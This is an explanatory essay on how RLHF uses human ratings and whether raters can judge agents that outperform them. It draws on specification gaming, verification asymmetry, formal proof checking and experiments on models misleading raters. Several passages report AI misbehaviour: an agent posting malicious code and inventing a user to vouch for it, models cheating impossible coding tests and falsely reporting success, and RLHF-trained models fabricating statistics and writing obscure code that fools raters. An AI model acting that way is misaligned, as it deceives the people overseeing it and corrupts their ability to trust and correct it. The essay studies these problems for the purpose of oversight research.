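# Whether human evaluation of AI agents keeps pace with their abilities

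## How human ratings train an agent, and what can go out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI agent on people's opinions of what it does. An agent here is any program that acts, whether by playing a video game, moving a simulated robot or answering a question. People called raters compare samples of the agent's behaviour and say which are better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. Training then adjusts the agent until it behaves in ways the reward model predicts raters will prefer. Developers also use ratings to compare finished agents, as do some public leaderboards.

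The method exists because many goals, such as giving a helpful answer, are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as a response to such problems and credits it with much of the success of ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which is all the training a language model receives after its first pass through huge amounts of text. A newer part of post-training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and AI systems now supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Human ratings are still used, though. According to Lambert, academic work finds that AI-generated preferences do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists material from users,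 human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that RLHF relies on a person's ability to judge whether an output is correct or valuable. Agents are improving faster than people, so it matters what happens to the ratings when agents become better than their raters or behave in ways the raters never anticipated.

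### From a choice to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the game score or any other ready-made measure of success. One neural network, the policy, chose the agent's actions, and a second, the reward model, gave each moment of behaviour a number.

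Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the game or simulator, and a standard learning algorithm trained it to choose actions that the reward model scored highly. The software cut clips of one or two seconds from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a rater in pairs. It also kept updating the reward model to fit all the choices so far. A rater could choose the left or right clip, call a tie, or press "can't tell", in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data.

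This took little human time. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical pair, and they saw clips from less than 1% of the agent's activity. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 choices did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 choices and gave more mixed results. The researchers also spent less than an hour teaching a hopping robot to do backflips, using about 900 of their own choices. OpenAI's announcement post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that staff spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand and got a less elegant flip.

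To turn choices into numbers, the reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If behaviour A has the score r_A and behaviour B has the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(-1.5) is about 0.22, and 1/1.22 is about 0.82. The model predicts that a rater will choose the first answer 82 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

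Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Each choice has a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the rater picks the first answer and about 1.70 if the rater picks the second, so the second choice changes the scores much more.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which would lower the 82% in the example to about 79%. This assumption reasonably describes a tired or careless rater, but it doesn't cover raters who all make the same mistake for the same reason. Nothing in the ratings distinguishes a shared mistake from a shared preference, so a reward model will fit either one.

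The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. The comparisons therefore don't measure whether either answer is good. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong.

A rater makes a relative judgement by choosing the better of two answers seen together, and an absolute judgement by assessing one answer alone, such as with a mark from 1 to 5 or a plain "good enough". Developers mostly train on relative judgements. Christiano and colleagues preferred them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also tested both kinds with a program in place of the human rater, which removed human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true rewards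 varied so much in scale, but neither kind was consistently better on the Atari games. Developers often use the two together. Some early language-model projects asked raters to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-step scale, then kept only which answer they preferred.

Ratings are also limited by the sample of behaviour that raters have seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats the learned score as standing for whatever the raters attended to in that sample. Outside it, the data do not fully determine the score. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. The labels in this test came from a program with access to the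 true reward, so the judging was flawless. The ratings still went out of date because they described how the agent played before it was trained.

The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons as the agent changes. According to Lambert, Meta did this in 14 stages for its Llama 2 model. But new comparisons help only if the people making them can still tell which output is better.

### Standard, discernment and protocol

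A rating process can fall behind an agent in several ways that are easy to confuse because they all produce the same kind of verdict.

A rater's standard consists of the criteria the rater applies and the quality the rater requires before accepting an answer. It is out of date if work that impressed people two years ago still earns full marks even though agents can now do far better, or if the criteria don't cover some kind of behaviour that has since appeared.

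Discernment is the ability to tell better work from worse and to notice errors. A rater can have excellent criteria but lack discernment. For example, they might insist that every proof be valid but be unable to follow the one they are rating.

The protocol for collecting ratings sets who judges, what they see, what help they have and what they are asked. The 2017 experiments show how much this matters. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it, and gave them the rule "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." On Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human ratings, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. For a four-legged robot, raters were told to prefer clips where it stood upright, which helped so much that the robot did better when trained on human ratings than on labels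 computed from the true reward. The protocol also includes a "can't tell" button, but it helps only when raters know they are confused.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let weaker judges reliably supervise stronger AI systems. Much of the research on it aims to find better protocols, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list several proposals. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

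Standard and discernment are the hardest pair to tell apart, but a simple model helps. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses it to study votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and may reject both. In the model, the rater perceives each answer as having a certain quality and has an acceptance threshold, r. If the perceived quality of both answers is below r, the rater rejects both. Otherwise the rater picks the one that seems better.

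Suppose answer A is polished but contains a serious error, while answer B is plain and correct. A rater who misses the error might see A as worth 8 out of 10 and B as worth 6. The outcome then depends on the threshold, and on whether the rater finds the error:

| Rater | Threshold r | A looks like | B looks like | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the error, easy to please | 5 | 8 | 6 | Picks A |
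| Misses the error, stricter | 7 | 8 | 6 | Picks A |
| Misses the error, very strict | 9 | 8 | 6 | Rejects both |
| Finds the error | 5 | 3 | 6 | Picks B |

Raising this rater's threshold from 5 to 9 makes the rater much harder to please but no better at finding errors. The correct answer doesn't win at any setting, and the order changes only if the rater notices the error. A threshold of 7 is arguably worse than 5, because a rater who judged each answer alone would reject the correct answer and accept the faulty one.

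A rater who starts to notice flaws in both answers will start rejecting both, even if their threshold for accepting an answer hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that votes alone cannot be used to distinguish this from a higher threshold, and suggest using answers with known flaws to tell the two apart.

A reward model fitted to comparisons is trained on which of two answers raters preferred, without information about their threshold for an acceptable answer. A higher threshold can still change which pairs raters choose between at all, but it doesn't by itself correct a wrong preference. When raters fail to see which answer is better and choose the worse one, the reward model is trained on that mistake. Absolute judgements are open to both problems, because the label "acceptable" changes meaning whenever the threshold moves and is wrong whenever the rater misses a serious error.

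### The simulated hand that seemed to grasp

The standard example of unanticipated behaviour is nine years old and comes from the same project as the Atari experiments. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. As OpenAI described it in 2017, the agent instead learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

The raters saw flat video from the camera's position, which gave them little sense of depth. A hand in front of a ball looked much like a hand closed around it, so they approved what they took to be a grasp. The reward model learned to score that image highly, and the policy learned to produce it. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns approval, and hovering in the right place was presumably easier to learn than gripping.

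The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for raters to estimate depth.

The raters had the right standard from the start, since they wanted a grasp and would have rejected anything they recognised as something else. They misjudged what they saw because the protocol hid the one fact they needed, and better information fixed this without new raters or new criteria. The agent was no more skilled than its judges, since almost anyone can pick up a ball. Ratings can therefore go wrong even when the judges are at least as capable as the agent, if the agent hits on something the protocol did not allow for. But somebody had to notice the trick before anyone could add the white lines, and in this case the truth was visible from another angle. It is less clear what would serve the same purpose as the lines when people rate a long piece of software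 or a legal analysis.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss the hand in *Specification gaming*, alongside other cases in which an agent satisfied the letter of its objective but missed the purpose. They had collected about 60 such cases. They worry that a strong learning algorithm can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would never reach, so a task description that was once good enough may stop being so as agents improve. They add that a surprising solution can also be a good one. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They place such moves and the tricks on one spectrum, and say that there is no objective way to distinguish them. A rater who sees unfamiliar behaviour must still decide whether it is a good solution or a trick.

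### Three views and five questions

Some researchers hold that people can judge what they cannot do, so ratings stay useful well after an agent has overtaken its raters. Others argue that training rewards the errors raters miss, which would make approval a worse guide as agents grow more capable. A third group would extend oversight in stages as the agent improves, starting with tasks people can judge and using what they learn there to judge harder ones. These groups disagree about whether raters' standards rise as agents improve, whether people can judge play stronger than their own, whether help from AI makes raters better judges, whether training on easier tasks carries over to harder ones, and whether developers can rewrite the criteria while the agent is still learning.

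## The case that people can judge what they cannot do

Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 Atari and robot experiments, bases his case for human oversight on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". He set it out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he worked at OpenAI. His plan was for AI systems to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend, while people judged the results. If judging this research is much easier than doing it, people can supervise systems that do it better than they could.

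Leike first draws on computer science to support the principle. Suppose someone asks for two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051. Finding them takes most people a while, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes seconds. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the same puzzle with two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible.

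Roughly, a problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class P if a computer can also find a solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a large class of problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

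Leike sees the same pattern in sport and peer review. He argues that any sport worth watching must be easy enough to judge that most of the audience can tell who is ahead, yet hard enough to play that the best players stand out. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, but separate committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about as often.

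Chance alone could produce much of the 77% agreement. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625), mostly by rejecting the same papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees judged correctly, since a bad paper can impress both.

Reviewing for the conference also requires less of people than rating advanced agents does. Its reviewers mostly write such papers themselves, so their work shows that judging a paper takes less time than writing one, but not that people can judge a paper they could never have written. Sports audiences are better evidence of that, because few spectators could play at the level they are watching, though they can also see from the scoreboard who is winning.

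### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 an AI system helped to produce an almost ideal case for Leike's principle. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one point into another using only polynomials, which are sums of products of the coordinates. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny volume at each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, nearby points stay distinct, so the map can be reversed near there. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed across the whole space, again using only polynomials.

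Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, casually announced a counterexample on social media. He had found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

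A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x - 3x²y - x³z

A checker has to show that two different inputs give the same output, which makes it impossible to work backwards. Tao lists three inputs that all go to (-1/4, 0, 0). The easiest is (0, 0, -1/4), where nearly every term vanishes. Another is (1, -3/2, 13/2). There xy is -3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both -1/2, and the rest is arithmetic with fractions:

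A = -13/16 + 9/16 = -1/4

B = -12/8 + 39/8 - 27/8 = 0

C = 2 + 9/2 - 13/2 = 0

The checker must also show that the determinant is the same everywhere. Very close to the origin, A is about z, B is about y and C is about 2x, which gives a determinant of -2. To confirm this value elsewhere, the checker works out how A, B and C each change with x, y and z, combines the nine rates of change using the standard formula, and sees that everything cancels except -2. Algebra software can do this easily, though it is tedious by hand.

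Tao called it "an extremely quick verification" and thought that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map. A determinant built from polynomials of this degree could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust between them. (Tao's post gives 1,299 for the first number, but the formula beside it comes to 1,329. Even a reader who could never have found the map can catch a slip like that.)

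People could check the counterexample without trusting Alpöge or the model, and without understanding why the map works. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the map independently with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs. Tao wrote his post partly to explain to himself why the map works, and he admits that he still lacks a fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step.

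### Results that settle the matter

The calculation above is an outcome check, a test of the result that doesn't require judging the work behind it. Counting the score at the end of a Go game is another, and someone who can't follow a game between two programs can still do it. When such a check exists, raters can evaluate an agent far more capable than they are, because the verdict doesn't depend on their ability to judge its work.

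Most proofs are much longer than a few lines of algebra, but software can check those too. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out mathematical statements and proofs in full. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of proving that 3 is odd in his presentation *Lean*. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The kernel accepts a proof that uses k = 1 but rejects one that uses k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. De Moura's point is that users need to trust only the kernel, not him or whatever wrote the proof.

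Writing proofs in this form used to be slow. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. AI systems can now do the translation. Anthropic's system generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

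The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a version in Lean with 43.1 million lines. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need about 500 days to finish it, but Lean's kernel has checked every logical step.

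The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but the team had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says the theorem is true but the proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

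This supports Leike's case because people can now rely on a proof that nobody could read, as the optimists promised. It also weakens that case, because the experts in the field who judged the original articles passed a faulty argument for an important theorem. The outcome check worked where expert reading had failed, so it is poor evidence that expert reading works when no such check exists.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

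A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

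Lean would accept this as a properly written statement but reject any supposed proof of it. A mistaken statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write something complicated, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove a claim unrelated to the real hypothesis.

An expert can usually spot this quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. For Axiom's theorem, Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines that someone would have to read to be sure what it means. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family. He hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He writes that by far the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. Presumably a badly defined group would have left the list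 incomplete and made the theorem false.

Sometimes a mismatch between a paper and its Lean code is obvious once somebody looks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining checks will fail. But a rater who gave full marks to any paper with working Lean code would be applying the wrong standard.

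Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right. But the Lean check gives readers no assurance about the written argument, so it would be a mistake to reward an agent for its written explanation on the basis of that check.

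Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, believes results checked in Lean, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Optimists can accept nearly all of this. In Axiom's case, the checker reduced the human task from following 43.1 million lines of proof to understanding 5,600 lines of definitions. That is still a lot of reading, and people can get it wrong, but they can do it.

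### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the principle itself. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that the comparison with NP is nearly circular. NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the comparison shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends. But computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can check every program and determine whether it will stop.

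The example is less damaging than it sounds, because a judge doesn't have to accept every program. One commenter under Wentworth's post said that if he asked for a program that stops and received one he couldn't follow, he would send it back. Others suggested asking for a proof along with the program. A reader's example about primes shows why this helps. Someone who multiplies two enormous primes knows that the result has exactly two prime factors. A person who sees only the result has to factor it to be sure, which is the puzzle that Cook calls practically impossible. If the first person also hands over the two primes, the check is quick. The same number can therefore be easy or hard to judge, depending on the evidence that comes with it.

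Wentworth's stronger point is that a producer who wants to mislead the judge, or is under some other pressure to do so, will look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. He says reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence.

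It is easier to show that software has a security hole, which takes one example, than to show that it has none, which requires ruling out every possible hole. The commenter who would send back unclear programs thinks the easier task is often enough. He argues that a reasonable chance of catching fraud makes it possible to delegate work, and that even a flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, which an AI system could do. Another reader replied that people want to know the work is safe to use, and an assistant that only reports problems can never show that.

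There is a little evidence on how often people fail to recognise a flaw that someone has shown them. Wentworth argued that people wouldn't notice when they had failed in this way, so a shortage of known examples proves little. That is true where nobody ever learns the right answer, but the first commenter replied that in software someone can settle the argument by carrying out the attack. He had also looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognise after an explanation. The contest is decent evidence about code but weaker evidence about subjects such as policy advice.

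Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the objection further in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that no plan from a highly capable AI system would be both powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before acting on it. A system that understands a subject better than people do can consider possibilities they would miss, and its plan can depend on effects they can't foresee.

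Leike responds with a proposal in which the AI system only has to help with research, and people throw away whatever they can't rigorously evaluate. His essay also describes a drawback. Suppose a system predicts biology superbly but can't explain its predictions, and uses them to design a drug. People can't tell from the design whether the drug is safe. They would need human trials, and even those could miss side effects that develop very slowly. If people reject everything of this kind, they avoid approving bad work but also lose good work. The policy protects the ratings by limiting what the system may be used for, so adopting it means accepting part of Yudkowsky's argument.

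### Work without an outcome check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their project CRUX, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

A likely reason for the gap is that developers can train an agent repeatedly on problems that a program can mark. Jason Wei says in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the difference between solving and checking has become one of the most important ideas in AI for this reason, now that reinforcement learning works across many kinds of task. In the CRUX result, the reviewers had no trouble recognising poor research, so it doesn't count against human judgement in general. But it can't show whether they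 would recognise research better than their own, or find a serious flaw in a paper that looked excellent.

When work has no formal check, how well people judge it seems to depend mainly on how soon its faults show up in use. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Leike says the same of smartphones, which buyers can compare far more easily than they could make. But using a website won't reveal a security hole. Leike grants that if reviewers can't run code because they suspect it is malicious, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw. He also mentions nutritional supplements, which customers can't test without expensive laboratory equipment, and says poor products often flood the market.

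The argument is therefore strong for games with a clear winner and for mathematics where people have checked the formal statement. It also holds for answers that come with their own evidence, as the Jacobian map did, and reasonably well for products whose failures soon become obvious to users. It is weak for secure software, drugs with delayed effects, and any long plan that people must approve before seeing the results. In those cases a rater has to confirm that nothing important is wrong, which a good-looking result does little to show.

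Alignment research, the work Leike most wants to hand over, falls between these groups. Some of it is formal mathematics, and he gives a theorem-proving system as an example of safe and useful help. Much of the rest can't be checked by its outcome, and he admits that researchers disagree about what counts as progress. But he argues persuasively that if the work were impossible to judge, human researchers would be in trouble too, because a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else.

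But human researchers don't usually go through thousands of rounds of training to please their reviewers. A critic quoted under *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting research because it looks promising to a reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. Leike thinks an imperfect measure can still be useful for a while, but he also expects OpenAI's models to eventually learn to fool their evaluators.

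## The case that training rewards the errors raters miss

A model can learn to fool its evaluators, as Leike expects, without trying to. Training repeatedly generates attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. An attempt can score well because it is good or because the rater overrated it, and the score doesn't show which. If raters trust any answer that cites statistics, the model will learn to cite statistics more often, including invented ones. Raters who never change become less useful over time because the model adapts to their mistakes.

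Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 Atari and robot experiments, now warns about RLHF, the method he helped to invent. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 alongside the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarises their shared view that RLHF is a temporary fix because it gives AI systems an incentive to score highly rather than to help people. Christiano told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he added that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants.

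His example came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then invented a user who vouched for the code to the project's human maintainer. The agent was trying to win a person's approval by deceit, but the incident doesn't show whether human ratings taught it to do so. Christiano's forecast also rests on much more than ratings, so the narrower claim about them needs its own evidence.

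### Keeping the best of 100 attempts

A small model shows how much of a winning score can be error. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, a rater scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. For each attempt,

perceived score = true quality + rater error

An attempt's quality and the rater's error are each measured from their average, so an average attempt has a quality of 0 and the rater's errors average 0. We assume that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are independent, so the rater is no more likely to overrate bad attempts than good ones.

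Suppose quality and error are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. Standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and its square is the variance. A perceived score is the sum of quality and error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's perceived score averages about 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55 above the mean.

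Quality makes up half of that score because it makes up half of the variance, 1/(1 + 1). The winning attempt is about 1.77 better than average, and the rater overrates it by the same amount.

Now suppose the attempts differ less in true quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the rater stays the same. The total variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.118 and the winner scores about 2.80. Quality now accounts for 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, of the variance. The winner is therefore only 0.56 better than average, and the remaining 2.24 of its score is error.

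Training could reward the errors raters miss once an agent has mastered the basics of a task and no longer makes terrible attempts. The remaining differences between attempts are small, so the rater's mistakes, though no larger than before, decide most comparisons. Under this model, agents need not get worse, and their average attempt may be much better than it used to be, but ratings would do less to improve them and a high score would be weaker evidence of quality.

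### Where the small model breaks

The model is optimistic because very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution, so the winner is always better than average and searching through more attempts always helps a little. Suppose instead that one attempt in 50 happens to find a trick that adds 10 points to the rater's score, whatever the attempt's real quality, much as the simulated hand did by hovering in front of the ball. If both standard deviations stay at 1, an attempt with the trick will beat practically any attempt without it.

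A set of 10 attempts usually contains no tricks, and the winner's quality averages about 0.9. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one trick rises to 87%, which lowers the winner's average quality to less than 0.6.

Quality and the rater's error may also be correlated. If good work is easy to recognise, they rise together and the rater does better than the model predicts. But an agent might make an answer more persuasive but less accurate. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 and error has a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of -0.5 between them makes the winner no better on average than an attempt picked at random, and a stronger negative correlation makes it worse than random.

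Training also repeats the selection many times, and each new batch of attempts comes from an agent that has learned from earlier ones. A tired rater who presses the wrong button may pick the wrong attempt, but the agent learns nothing consistent from this because the next slip will favour something else. If the rater is impressed every time an answer sounds confident, however, the agent can learn to sound confident. The small model doesn't distinguish between these errors, so it overstates the harm that carelessness does in long training and understates the harm from consistent blind spots.

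### Why an agent's errors may be harder to catch than a person's

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to the plan Leike favours, in which AI agents do alignment research and people review it. The researchers argue that even if the agents sabotage nothing, the research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe. They are concerned about tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one.

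They give four reasons to expect that reviewers will catch fewer of an agent's errors than of a human researcher's:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, for example, and so tip off the model it is testing.
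- Solutions for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.
- Copies of an agent share their training and internal settings, so they are likely to make the same mistake. Ten papers that look like ten separate signs of safety could all depend on one false assumption.

Only the first of these comes from training on human approval. The others would apply, at least in part, to an agent that had learned entirely from outcome checks. The usual remedy of asking for a second study does not work on a shared mistake, but a reviewer who knows how agents behave may find a strange one easy to fix, or even to spot.

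Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that recent models cut corners. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures are better evidence that agents take shortcuts than that reviewers overlook them, because the developers caught these cases and the paper concedes that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

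In most fields, later work exposes mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot count on this, because a company that wrongly concludes a system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

### An experiment with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the selection argument directly. People judged models' answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers. The models were small even by 2024 standards, with about seven billion parameters each.

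In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. These raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

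Automated rewards replaced these raters during training. For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that the students also relied on a few simple tests.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. It changed how often people approved them when they were wrong:

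| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

These percentages cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from the model failing on different questions. Across right and wrong answers together, raters in the first reading setup made mistakes 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

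The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Student raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which it often passed. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but was laid out so clearly that raters could easily find the mistake.

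The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the damage, as the selection argument predicts.

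### How much of that result survives

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the reading experiment when they tried to build on its code. They describe these faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. During training, the software cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models never received the passages.

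The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward couldn't favour that answer. Training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but truncated the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts.

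Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything either. That fits their own raters, who had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Such a passage is nearly 4,000 words, which most adults would need about 15 minutes to read. But the paper doesn't mention the restriction, and the argument is a weaker defence for hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer.

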